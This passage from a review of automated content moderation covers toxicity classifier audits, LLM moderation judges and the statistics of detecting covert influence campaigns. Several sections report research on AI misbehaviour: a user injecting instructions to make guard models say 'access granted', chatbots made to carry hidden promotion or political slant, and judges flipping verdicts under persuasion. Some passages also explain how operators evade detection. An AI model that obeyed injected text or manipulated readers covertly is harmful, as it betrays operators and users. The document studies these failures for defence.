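The bias was also present in other companies' products. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial services in 2024 with more than five million queries. In one experiment they changed only the name of a group in a sentence and compared the scores. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the same sentence about being white, so a minority's name does not always raise the score. The word "gay" had one of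 the strongest effects, scoring on average 0.24 higher than the corresponding heterosexual term. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of the five.

They also masked words in misclassified texts, much as Shen and colleagues did with other texts, and found that names of groups, such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim", pushed harmless texts over the threshold. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" kept hateful texts below it. Attackers can exploit this second effect by adding friendly words, but nobody had altered these texts.

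### Five commercial services compared

The main part of the 2025 audit used four existing datasets to measure how often each service missed hateful texts and how often it flagged harmless ones. Civil Comments contains long comments from a news commenting platform, and their hostility is mostly explicit. HateXplain contains shorter posts with explicit hostility. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hostility, and a language model wrote part of ToxiGen. Each cell of the table gives the false negative rate (the share of hateful texts missed), followed by the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts flagged).

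| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 33% or 54% / 6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |

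The audit reports a false negative rate of 33.2 percent for OpenAI on ToxiGen. This is inconsistent with the 70.3 percent accuracy in the same row, which implies a rate of about 54 percent, given that half of ToxiGen's texts are hateful.

Every service missed a larger share of the toxic text in ToxiGen than in Civil Comments, and for Perspective that share rose from about a fifth to three quarters. Perspective recognised 85 percent of the implicit derogation in HateCheck, but HateCheck's sentences name a group outright and say something plainly degrading about it in a few words. ToxiGen includes less direct sentences, such as one that ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin, where the reader has to work out which group the writer means.

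Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was still 0.83. It usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, but most scores stayed below the threshold. A site worried about implicit hostility could lower its threshold to catch more, and because the false positive rate on ToxiGen was only 1 percent, it could accept some additional false positives. It could accept far fewer on SBIC, which consists of real posts. The AUC there was 0.74, and Perspective already flagged 22 percent of the harmless texts while missing more than half of the hateful ones.

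The audit reports most of its results as an AUC for each target group. To make the groups comparable, the researchers mixed the texts about each group with an equal number drawn from the whole collection. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored 0.90 for texts about women but only 0.73 for texts about LGBTQ people and 0.72 for texts about Latino people. Microsoft's service scored 0.49 for texts about LGBTQ people, no better than guessing. Google's service made the most extreme errors. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people, only half of which were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. For texts about disabled people, by contrast, the usual error across most services was to miss hateful texts.

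Two of the researchers read a sample of about 900 false positives and 1,100 false negatives from HateXplain and ToxiGen to find out what kinds of texts caused the errors. Counter-speech made up between 6 and 9 percent of the false positives, depending on the service. The share made up of reclaimed slurs ranged from 0 percent for Perspective and Google to 10 percent for OpenAI, though other harmless uses of slurs accounted for 23 percent of Perspective's false positives. Implicit hostility made up between 19 and 28 percent of the false negatives. These are shares of each service's errors, so they do not show how often a service misclassifies counter-speech or reclaimed slurs. HateCheck remains the better source for those rates, although its figures for Perspective are from 2020.

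The readers also disagreed with some of the original labels. They judged 13 percent of Perspective's sampled false positives to be hateful and 11 percent of its sampled false negatives not to be hateful, so Perspective may have been right in those cases. They could not decide on roughly another tenth of the sample.

### A day of ordinary tweets

Hateful texts may make up half of a typical test collection but only a tiny share of posts on a real platform. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how classifiers perform under real conditions. It drew random samples of 20,000 tweets from all those posted over 24 hours in September 2022, one for each of eight languages and one for each of four countries where most people tweet in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. On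 average, only 0.7 percent were hateful, ranging from 0.2 percent in Kenya to 1.7 percent in India.

The researchers judged classifiers by average precision, which is the mean of the precision measured at each hateful tweet when the tweets are sorted from highest to lowest score. A perfect ranking gets 100 percent, and a random one gets roughly the share of hateful tweets in the sample, which is below 1 percent for most languages. The table gives the results for Perspective's identity attack score. For languages other than English, the HateCheck column uses sentences from *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the functional tests to ten languages.

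| Language | Academic collections | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59% | 95% | 10% |
| French | 40% | 97% | 38% |
| Spanish | 51% | 96% | 34% |
| German | 54% | 96% | 19% |
| Portuguese | 31% | 95% | 15% |
| Indonesian | 66% | – | 11% |
| Arabic | 19% | 90% | 10% |

Part of the drop from the artificial tests to the random tweets occurs because precision falls when hateful texts are rare, even if the classifier is no worse. The 10 percent for English is still about 25 times what a random ranking would achieve. Perspective is therefore not useless on real tweets, but a moderator who acts on its verdicts will mostly act on tweets that are not hateful.

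Classifiers also often mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones. Of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each sample ranked highest for hate, an average of 32 percent were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, so misclassifying even a small share of them produces many false alarms. Other mistakes involved tweets that reported someone else's hateful remark, and replies that annotators could not judge without seeing the tweet they answered.

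The hateful tweets that classifiers missed were disproportionately about politics and gender. Political hostility is common on Twitter and made up as much as 66 percent of the hate in the German sample, but researchers have rarely collected it. Classifiers did better where the targets of hate in academic collections resembled those in the random tweets, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. Performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. These results suggest, though from only twelve samples, that a smaller collection covering the neglected targets would help more than another large one of the usual kind.

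Some of the misses occur because definitions of hate speech differ. Tonneau and colleagues label a tweet that calls the Greens vermin as hateful, but HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as not hateful because capitalists are not a protected group. No classifier could match both definitions. A platform that treats attacks on political parties as hate speech must also decide where legitimate criticism ends.

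Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much work the best available classifiers would save human moderators. If moderators reviewed the 1 percent of tweets with the highest scores, they would find between 20 and 40 percent of the hate in most samples. To find more than 80 percent, they would have to review at least a tenth of all tweets, about 5.1 million a day in English alone. Large platforms can do better because they have private models, reports from users and information about accounts.

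The study's main weakness is that even 20,000 random tweets contain few hateful ones. The Kenyan sample had 31 and the Indian sample 430, so the results for individual countries are uncertain. All the tweets also come from one platform and one day.

### Incivility in politics

Political scientists have often used toxicity scores to measure incivility, but incivility includes more than insults. A politician can also be uncivil by mocking an opponent or questioning their motives in clean language. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with the judgements of human coders. Hartmann and colleagues report that the highest F1 in this comparison was 0.33.

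The audit covered every threshold, so a poor choice of threshold cannot explain the F1 of 0.33. But that score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of uncivil tweets. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, a program that flagged every tweet would also score 0.33.

*Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) reports that incivility rose 23 percent over a decade. The study applied a classifier it describes as validated to all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009. The 2026 review lists it among the studies that used a toxicity score to measure something else without addressing the difference. The trend could still be real, because a classifier can show that a debate is getting ruder if its errors stay constant. The finding is in doubt only if the errors changed over the decade, for example because politicians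 began to swear more but attacked each other no more than before.

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) reports a similar failure on television news. People perceived clear differences in civility between three programmes, but Perspective could not reliably tell the programmes apart. The researchers traced part of the problem to individual words that raised the score wherever they occurred, so a calm report can look hostile because it contains a word that is common in the news.

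### The same insult in another language

A further problem with comparing countries is that a score of 0.7 may reflect different levels of toxicity in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite two studies of this. Nogara and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97.

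A site that used one threshold for every language would therefore remove too many German posts and leave abusive Hindi posts up. A researcher comparing average scores might conclude that Germans are ruder than their neighbours.

A classifier can score well for a country and still have such gaps. In *HateDay*, Perspective's average precision was 43 percent for India and 12 percent for the United States. The Indian sample had more hateful tweets, and 41 percent of them attacked a religion, usually Islam, a kind of hate that academic datasets cover relatively well. For Nigeria, Perspective's average precision was 9 percent, while a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets reached 31 percent. Part of that lead may come from the labels, since *HateDay*'s annotation instructions drew on the same definition that the Nigerian classifier's developers had used.

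### Scores that change over time

An audit's results apply to the classifier as it was on the day of the test, and Jigsaw did not announce every change to Perspective. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al.) measured how much the scores had changed and whether the changes affected published conclusions.

Pozzobon's team used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into two halves. Researchers give the first half, the prompt, to a language model and score its continuation with Perspective. The prompts' original scores date from before September 2020, and the team rescored the prompts in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 that had not counted as toxic now did. The team puts the drop in toxic prompts at 49 percent, but its own table gives 21,744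 toxic prompts before and 11,676 after, a drop of 46 percent.

The change was even larger for whole sentences. The collection originally had 25,000 sentences that scored 0.75 or more, but only about 5,200 of them still did by 2023.

Nobody relabelled the sentences by hand, so we can't tell which version was right. The newer version of Perspective may have stopped flagging harmless words or started missing real hostility. Either way, a researcher who scored a new language model in 2023 and compared it with published figures from 2020 would have credited the language model with an improvement that came from the change in Perspective.

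HELM, a widely used public benchmark of language models, used Perspective to measure how often each of 37 models produced toxic text. It scored each model when it joined the benchmark and kept the old results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' outputs with Perspective in April 2023, the results changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One of OpenAI's older models rose from 35th to 23rd.

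The changes in rank look more dramatic than the changes in score. That model's share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7 to 9.0 percent, but it moved twelve places because many models had nearly the same share. The least toxic models hardly moved at all. Still, HELM had been running for only about six months.

The remedy is to compare only scores produced at the same time by the same version. After Perspective closes, researchers will have to rely on saved scores.

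### Was the measure valid?

In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective was never fit for its central role in research. An instrument is valid if it measures what its users think it measures, and a good test result alone does not establish this. Many datasets with toxicity labels use Jigsaw's annotation scheme or one derived from it, so Perspective's agreement with those labels shows that Jigsaw's model has learned to apply that scheme.

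In the 2025 audit, Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, a collection that Jigsaw published, and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the three other collections. The 0.97 matches the figures in Jigsaw's documentation. The difficulty of detecting implicit hostility may explain some of the gap, but Perspective did worst on HateXplain, where the hostility is mostly explicit.

According to the review, Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, so researchers can measure a bias against a dialect but cannot tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. The documentation also did not mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the review cites from a study by Talas and Hutchings (2023). An insult after that point would not have affected the score.

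In *HateDay*, Perspective outperformed the open-source hate speech classifiers on random tweets in every supported language except German, where it trailed by half a percentage point. It also beat the two language models in the study, though these were small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Earlier evaluations on academic datasets had found academic classifiers ahead of Perspective. Tonneau and colleagues suggest the results differ because Jigsaw built Perspective to cope with unfamiliar text, while academic developers aimed for good results on their own datasets.

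Critics also credit Jigsaw with publishing technical papers, training data and tests of its own model's bias. Perspective's faults are unusually well documented partly because of this openness. The 2025 audit found that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI disclosed much less about their services, and that only Perspective's developers gave real guidance on choosing a threshold. In the audit's side-by-side tests, Google's and Microsoft's services usually had a lower AUC than Perspective.

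Neither answer justifies the studies that used a toxicity score to measure something else. Perspective may have been the best available tool for finding hateful tweets and still have been a poor measure of incivility in Congress.

### The missing label

All these audits depend on labels that mark whether a text is toxic, hateful, offensive or uncivil, but none of the labels marks whether it is part of a hidden attempt to shift opinion. SASS comes closest with its category for gaslighting, but even there the authors judged single sentences they had written themselves. In *HateDay*, a note from one of the fake parents in the hospital debate would count as neutral. The audits can therefore show which groups and kinds of speech a classifier misjudges, but they don't estimate how much manipulation it misses.

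*HateDay* is informative about hate speech because it samples tweets at random, but random sampling is badly suited to finding a campaign. The English sample contains 20,000 of roughly 51 million tweets, or about one in 2,550. If thirty accounts had each posted ten tweets that day, the chance of the sample including any of those 300 would be about 11 percent, and an annotator who saw one would not have seen the other 299.

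## Tests of language models as judges of single messages

If any detector can find subtle manipulation in single messages, it is probably a language model. A site can describe in words what the model should look for, such as contempt for a political party or hidden advertising, so it doesn't need an existing label for manipulation or have to pay people to label thousands of examples. A large language model has also learned a good deal of history, slang and politics from its training text, so it may recognise an allusion that Perspective would miss.

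### From a written policy to a verdict

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic procedure. A program joins three pieces of text into one prompt, *q*: an instruction to decide whether some content breaks a policy, the policy itself, and the message. The language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the site flags the message if

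P(violation | *q*) > τ

where τ is the site's threshold. Many judges also write out their reasoning before they answer, so a moderator can read it.

A language model judge receives its definition of toxicity along with each message, so a site can change the rule by editing a sentence. Jigsaw would have to retrain Perspective to change its definition. Both produce a score, but a judge's 0.6 is the probability that the model will answer "violation", which need not match the share of people who would object.

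Despite this flexibility, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the company's policy-reading models. These models are also too slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal judge examines. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement on large platforms, where language models typically handle only ambiguous cases. Messages that the smaller classifier lets through are not passed to the judge, so if that classifier looks for toxicity, the judge will not examine the thirty courteous notes about the hospital.

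### A test on Bluesky

The best recent evidence for judges is *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected posts from the social network Bluesky, including any images, and gave several models Bluesky's rules. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the results for 1,000 random posts. The last row is Bluesky's own system, which combines automated labelling with human moderators.

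| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini found two thirds of the harmful posts, while Bluesky found about an eighth. But almost half of the posts that Gemini flagged were harmless, and Bluesky flagged no harmless posts in this sample. F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, which might not suit a site that removes posts automatically. The sample is also small, and only 2.7 percent of its posts were harmful, so two or three posts can change recall by ten percentage points.

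The judges did better on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not moderated but that resembled content it had. The researchers considered about 35 percent of these posts harmful, and Gemini caught 87 percent of the harmful ones with a precision of 0.80.

When the prompt gave the policy only as label names and short descriptions, the models flagged far too many messages. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25 percent.

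These results provide limited evidence about hostility, because only three of Bluesky's nine main labels ("rude", "intolerance" and "threat") cover it. The other six cover sexual, graphic or self-harm content, and none of the nine covers covert influence.

### Guard models and the author of the prompt

Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral are guard models, which developers train specifically to judge whether content is safe. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. On Bluesky's random posts they did worse than Llama 4 Scout and Mistral, the general models they were built from. Llama Guard's developers had trained it to apply its own list of harms, but it scored even lower (0.14) when Majumdar and colleagues let it use that list. Shieldstral's developers had trained it to accept different policies, but it flagged 34 percent of the random posts.

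OpenAI had better results with its own guard models. Using its own test set, it gave each model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger guard model did so for 46.3 percent of the texts, compared with 32.5 percent for the model it came from and 43.2 percent for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking. Even the larger guard model made at least one mistake on more than half of the texts. More recent guard models are small enough to run on modest hardware. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that started from a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and accepts any policy written in ordinary language.

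OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says that "the developer always decides what policy to use" and presents this as an advantage. The developer's control over the policy is also the main political problem with such judges. A town council could define criticism of a hospital closure as manipulation, and a judge that follows instructions well would flag the critics' messages.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, worry about how using a language model as a judge would affect communities that moderate themselves. Volunteers now argue over hard cases and change their rules in the process. If a prompted model does this work, the volunteers lose practice, and whoever maintains the prompt may keep it secret to make evasion harder. The site also does not fully control the model, because the developer's instructions take priority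 over the site's. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should assist human moderators and that people need a way to appeal.

Sometimes the community doesn't write its own rules. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies that developers can paste into a prompt, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, built an AI agent that searches the web and drafts a whole policy from a short description. In several subject areas, its drafts worked about as well as sections written by experts.

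Two models can apply the same rules differently. One Bluesky post insulted Christ and the reader in obscene terms. Gemma 4 labelled it intolerance, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it rude. Two of the researchers independently reviewed such disagreements and picked the better verdict, but their agreement was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Unlike older classifiers, a language-model judge reads the message under review as part of its prompt, so the message's author can try to give it instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" against the operator's instructions. The larger guard model resisted 73 percent of the time and the smaller one 51 percent. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting that it does not recommend for these models, so the figures do not measure how often a hostile post would fool them as moderators.

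### Hostility that needs background knowledge

Readers often need background knowledge to recognize implicit hostility. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) sorts implicit hostility into shallow, targeted and context-dependent cases and uses a different detection method for each. This approach beat earlier systems on four test collections and took less time than existing methods that rely on language models. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a language model to write background information about a post, which a detector can take into account.

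*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o, released in 2024, often misread hatred expressed through metaphor. This is weak evidence about current models, which have had two more years of development. A better model can explain what a phrase alludes to because the answer is somewhere in its training text, but it cannot work out what the previous commenter wrote from general knowledge.

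### Partisan contempt and propaganda techniques

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) reports a field experiment that used such scores. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A small classifier first picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it expressed dislike of the other party's supporters or support for partisan violence. A post counted as polarising if at least four of the answers were yes.

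For a week, the extension moved these posts down for one group of participants and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had a control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their controls, those who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

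Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan feeling, but both intervals come close to zero. The two changes went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which strengthens the case for a real effect. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds.

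The experiment suggests that even an old language model can pick out posts that affect how readers feel about their opponents. The model's mistakes also had limited consequences, because a misread post only appeared further down. "We didn't remove anything", the co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), moving antidemocratic posts down reduced animosity about as much as removing them.

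But partisan contempt is not the same as manipulation. Before the intervention, 34 percent of the political posts in Republican feeds and 29 percent in Democratic feeds counted as polarising. Most of these posts probably did not come from covert operators. Many people really do dislike the other party, and the judge had no information that could distinguish them from someone paid to sound like them.

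A similar problem affects the search for propaganda techniques. Researchers commonly use a list of 23 techniques, including loaded language, appeals to fear, and whataboutism (answering a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults). Language models can help recognise slanted writing. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which several models produced 48,330 labels for media bias, and classifiers trained on them did about as well as those trained on experts' labels.

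Slanted writing is also easy to produce. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, had GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 attack 972 press releases from American government agencies and laboratories using each technique on the list. Each model wrote a long and a short version, for a total of 134,136 texts. The team did not test whether a judge could identify the techniques. Even a judge that identified them perfectly would not necessarily have found manipulation, because honest people use the same rhetoric. A mother afraid of losing the nearest emergency ward will appeal to fear and may exaggerate.

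### Concealed intent in a chatbot's answers

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether judges can detect the intent behind a text. They studied chatbots' answers rather than people's posts, which let them control the intent. They defined ten kinds of hidden intention, including undisclosed product promotion, political slant and false claims of consensus ("most people think"). They then had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, answer 4,000 questions and include an overt example of one of the ten in half of the answers.

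The researchers tested each judge with two prompts, one describing the kind of manipulation to look for and one asking only whether the answer contained any hidden intention. All the judges are from 2025 except GPT-5.4, which the researchers added in 2026. The percentages are averages over the ten kinds of manipulation.

| Judge | Missed, kind described | False alarms, kind described | Missed, general question | False alarms, general question |
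|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 44% | 1% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23% | 8% | 23% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 17% | 7% | 48% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 15% | 8% | 40% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 12% | 13% | 9% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 14% | 12% | 18% | 22% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |
| Magistral Medium | 13% | 14% | 10% | 44% |
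| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |

When given a description of the kind of manipulation to look for, most judges caught more than four fifths of the manipulated answers. They did better than trained classifiers, whose F1 fell below 0.15 for several kinds when the topic changed. With only the general question, OpenAI's o3 missed half of the manipulated answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the clean ones. Giving the judge all ten descriptions at once helped only partly. GPT-5.4 then missed 18 percent of the manipulated answers and flagged 21 percent of the clean ones, which is far too many false alarms when manipulation is rare.

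Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models do not close the gap and that the difficulty may be fundamental. The first claim rests largely on GPT-5.4, which had a slightly lower F1 than GPT-4.1 on the general question. But its two error rates add up to 37 percent, compared with 39 percent for GPT-4.1, so it distinguished manipulative answers from the others about as well and only flagged manipulation less readily. Some of the false alarms may also be correct, since an answer can contain manipulation that the researchers did not plant. The study did not include the leading models of late 2026, so its results do not establish a limit on how well those models can perform.

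### How firmly judges hold their verdicts

A judge can be right on average and still change its verdict when someone argues with it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, measured this in nine models from 2025 and early 2026 across 14 judging tasks. For toxicity, it used ToxiGen sentences chosen to be borderline, 100 for yes-or-no verdicts and 100 for scores from 1 to 5. On the five-point scale, only a move of at least two points counted as a change.

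The researchers first checked whether verdicts changed when nothing relevant had changed. They repeated the same prompt ten times, added random characters to the instructions, and swapped the order of two arguments. Averaged over all tasks, between 2 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) and 9 percent (Grok 4.1 Reasoning) of verdicts changed. These are the most relevant figures for a site that asks a model once and acts on the answer.

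They then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. On the yes-or-no toxicity task, mild doubt changed 19 percent of verdicts, a counterargument changed 14 percent, and an appeal to expert authority changed 17 percent. Claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 25 percent, and mixing these tactics changed 22 percent. When another language model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, 69 percent of verdicts changed. The next table shows each model's average across the six kinds of pressure.

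| Judge | Toxicity verdicts changed, yes or no | Toxicity verdicts changed, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 8% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1 | 43% | 19% |

The researchers left reasoning on for Grok 4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models and turned it off for the OpenAI and Claude models. Across all 14 tasks, the three models with reasoning on kept their verdicts most often. Some of the apparent difference between companies may therefore come from this setting, so the results don't cleanly rank the models.

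In the five datasets with known answers, 56 to 63 percent of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct label, as did 70 percent of those under the adaptive arguments. One exception was toxicity on the five-point scale, where 58 percent of the changes after the false claim about reviewers were corrections.

Using borderline sentences raised these rates. On an ordinary sample from one of the other datasets, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive arguments worked just as well. Most moderation systems today don't let users argue with the judge. An automated appeals process would, and a persistent troll with a language model might then win more appeals than an honest user who complains once.

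The study also found that verdicts were more likely to change on items where the nine models had initially disagreed. A site could therefore run several models and send the items they disagree on to a person.

### What one text cannot contain

Suppose that a later model has none of these faults. It reads one of the parents' notes about the hospital. The judge may correctly observe that the note dwells on the savings and leaves out the longer drive to the next emergency ward. That is framing, but a sincere parent could frame the matter in the same way. Bayes' rule shows what the judge can conclude about the author:

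odds that the note is part of an operation, after reading = odds before reading × P(text | operation) / P(text | sincere author)

If the contractor imitates real parents well, a contractor is about as likely as a real parent to write the note. The fraction is then close to 1, and reading the note barely changes the odds. A more capable judge can estimate the fraction more accurately but cannot change it, because it depends on how the two kinds of author write.

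Real operators may carelessly leave odd phrases or factual errors in their texts, and a better reader will catch more of these. Signs of AI writing are a less reliable clue, since many sincere people use AI to help them write. Judging whether a text was AI-generated was also the least stable task in *Jagged Judges*, where the false claim about three reviewers changed 71 percent of the yes-or-no verdicts. An operator who knows which traces a judge looks for can also have a language model remove them.

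A language model can be given more than a single message. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* includes the account's name, and OpenAI designed its guard models to accept whole chats. Majumdar and colleagues judged each Bluesky post alone, but they say future judges should be given more context, including conversation threads and activity across the platform. If all thirty hospital notes were in one prompt, even a mediocre judge might detect that thirty parents had changed their minds in the same week for the same reasons.

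## Theory: what is gained by scoring many messages together

Averaging the scores of many messages is simpler than giving all the messages to a language model, and it can work even when no two of them look alike. If a contractor's messages differ slightly but consistently from other people's, averaging reduces the chance variation and preserves the difference.

### From one message to a hundred

Suppose a score averages slightly higher for manipulative messages than for ordinary ones, by δ = 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores for both kinds of message follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with the same spread, the two curves almost coincide.

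AUC compares a random manipulative message with a random ordinary one. The difference between their scores has an average of δ and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so

AUC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its average. For δ = 0.2 the AUC is 0.56, hardly better than guessing.

Now score *n* messages from each account and take the average. If the messages are independent, so that an unusually high score on one is no guide to the next, the variance of the average falls to 1/*n*. The gap between the two kinds of account stays at δ, and

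AUC = Φ(δ√*n*/√2)

With 100 messages the gap is ten times as large relative to the spread, and the AUC rises to 0.92.

Researchers have argued over the same point in the detection of machine-written text. They often measure how far apart two sources are by total variation, which is 0 if both sources produce any given text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that when the two sources are equally common, even the best possible detector has an error rate of ½(1 − total variation). In the example above, total variation is about 0.08 for a single message, so that detector would be wrong about 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

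Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, estimated total variation between web text and the output of GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes. The larger the model, the smaller the separation, which suggested that detection would become steadily harder. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that someone who suspects a Twitter account of being a bot usually has many posts to examine. They proved that the number of independent texts needed for a given AUC grows in proportion to

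(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC))

where TV is total variation. A model that halves its distance from human writing therefore makes a detector need four times as many texts, but any remaining difference is detectable in the end.

In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 for single passages to 0.97 for pairs from the same source. Under the normal formula, two independent passages would raise it only to about 0.81, so some of the gain may have come from how the team built and trained on the pairs. Paraphrasing the machine-generated text lowered detection performance by about 15 percent, though longer passages remained easier to detect than short ones.

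*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes independent samples and full knowledge of how both sources write. A site looking for a covert campaign has neither. The site also has to pick a score that differs between the campaign's messages and everyone else's. If the contractor's notes are exactly as polite as those of real parents, δ is 0 for toxicity, and averaging a million toxicity scores still gives an AUC of 0.5.

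An operator can also shrink the gap on purpose by diluting an account with ordinary chat, which works much like adding friendly words to an insult. If half of the account's messages are about football or the weather, the average difference falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the AUC for 100 independent messages drops from 0.92 to 0.76.

### Errors that messages share

Messages from one account are rarely independent, because their author tends to return to the same topics in the same dialect and style. A retired nurse who writes bluntly about hospitals may score high on many messages without manipulating anybody.

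Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two messages from one account, among accounts of the same kind. The variance of the average is then [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n* instead of 1/*n*. The table shows the resulting AUC for δ = 0.2.

| Messages per account | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
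| 100 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

A correlation of 0.05 between messages would be hard to see on a graph, but it means 100 messages provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones. Adding more messages can never raise that above 20.

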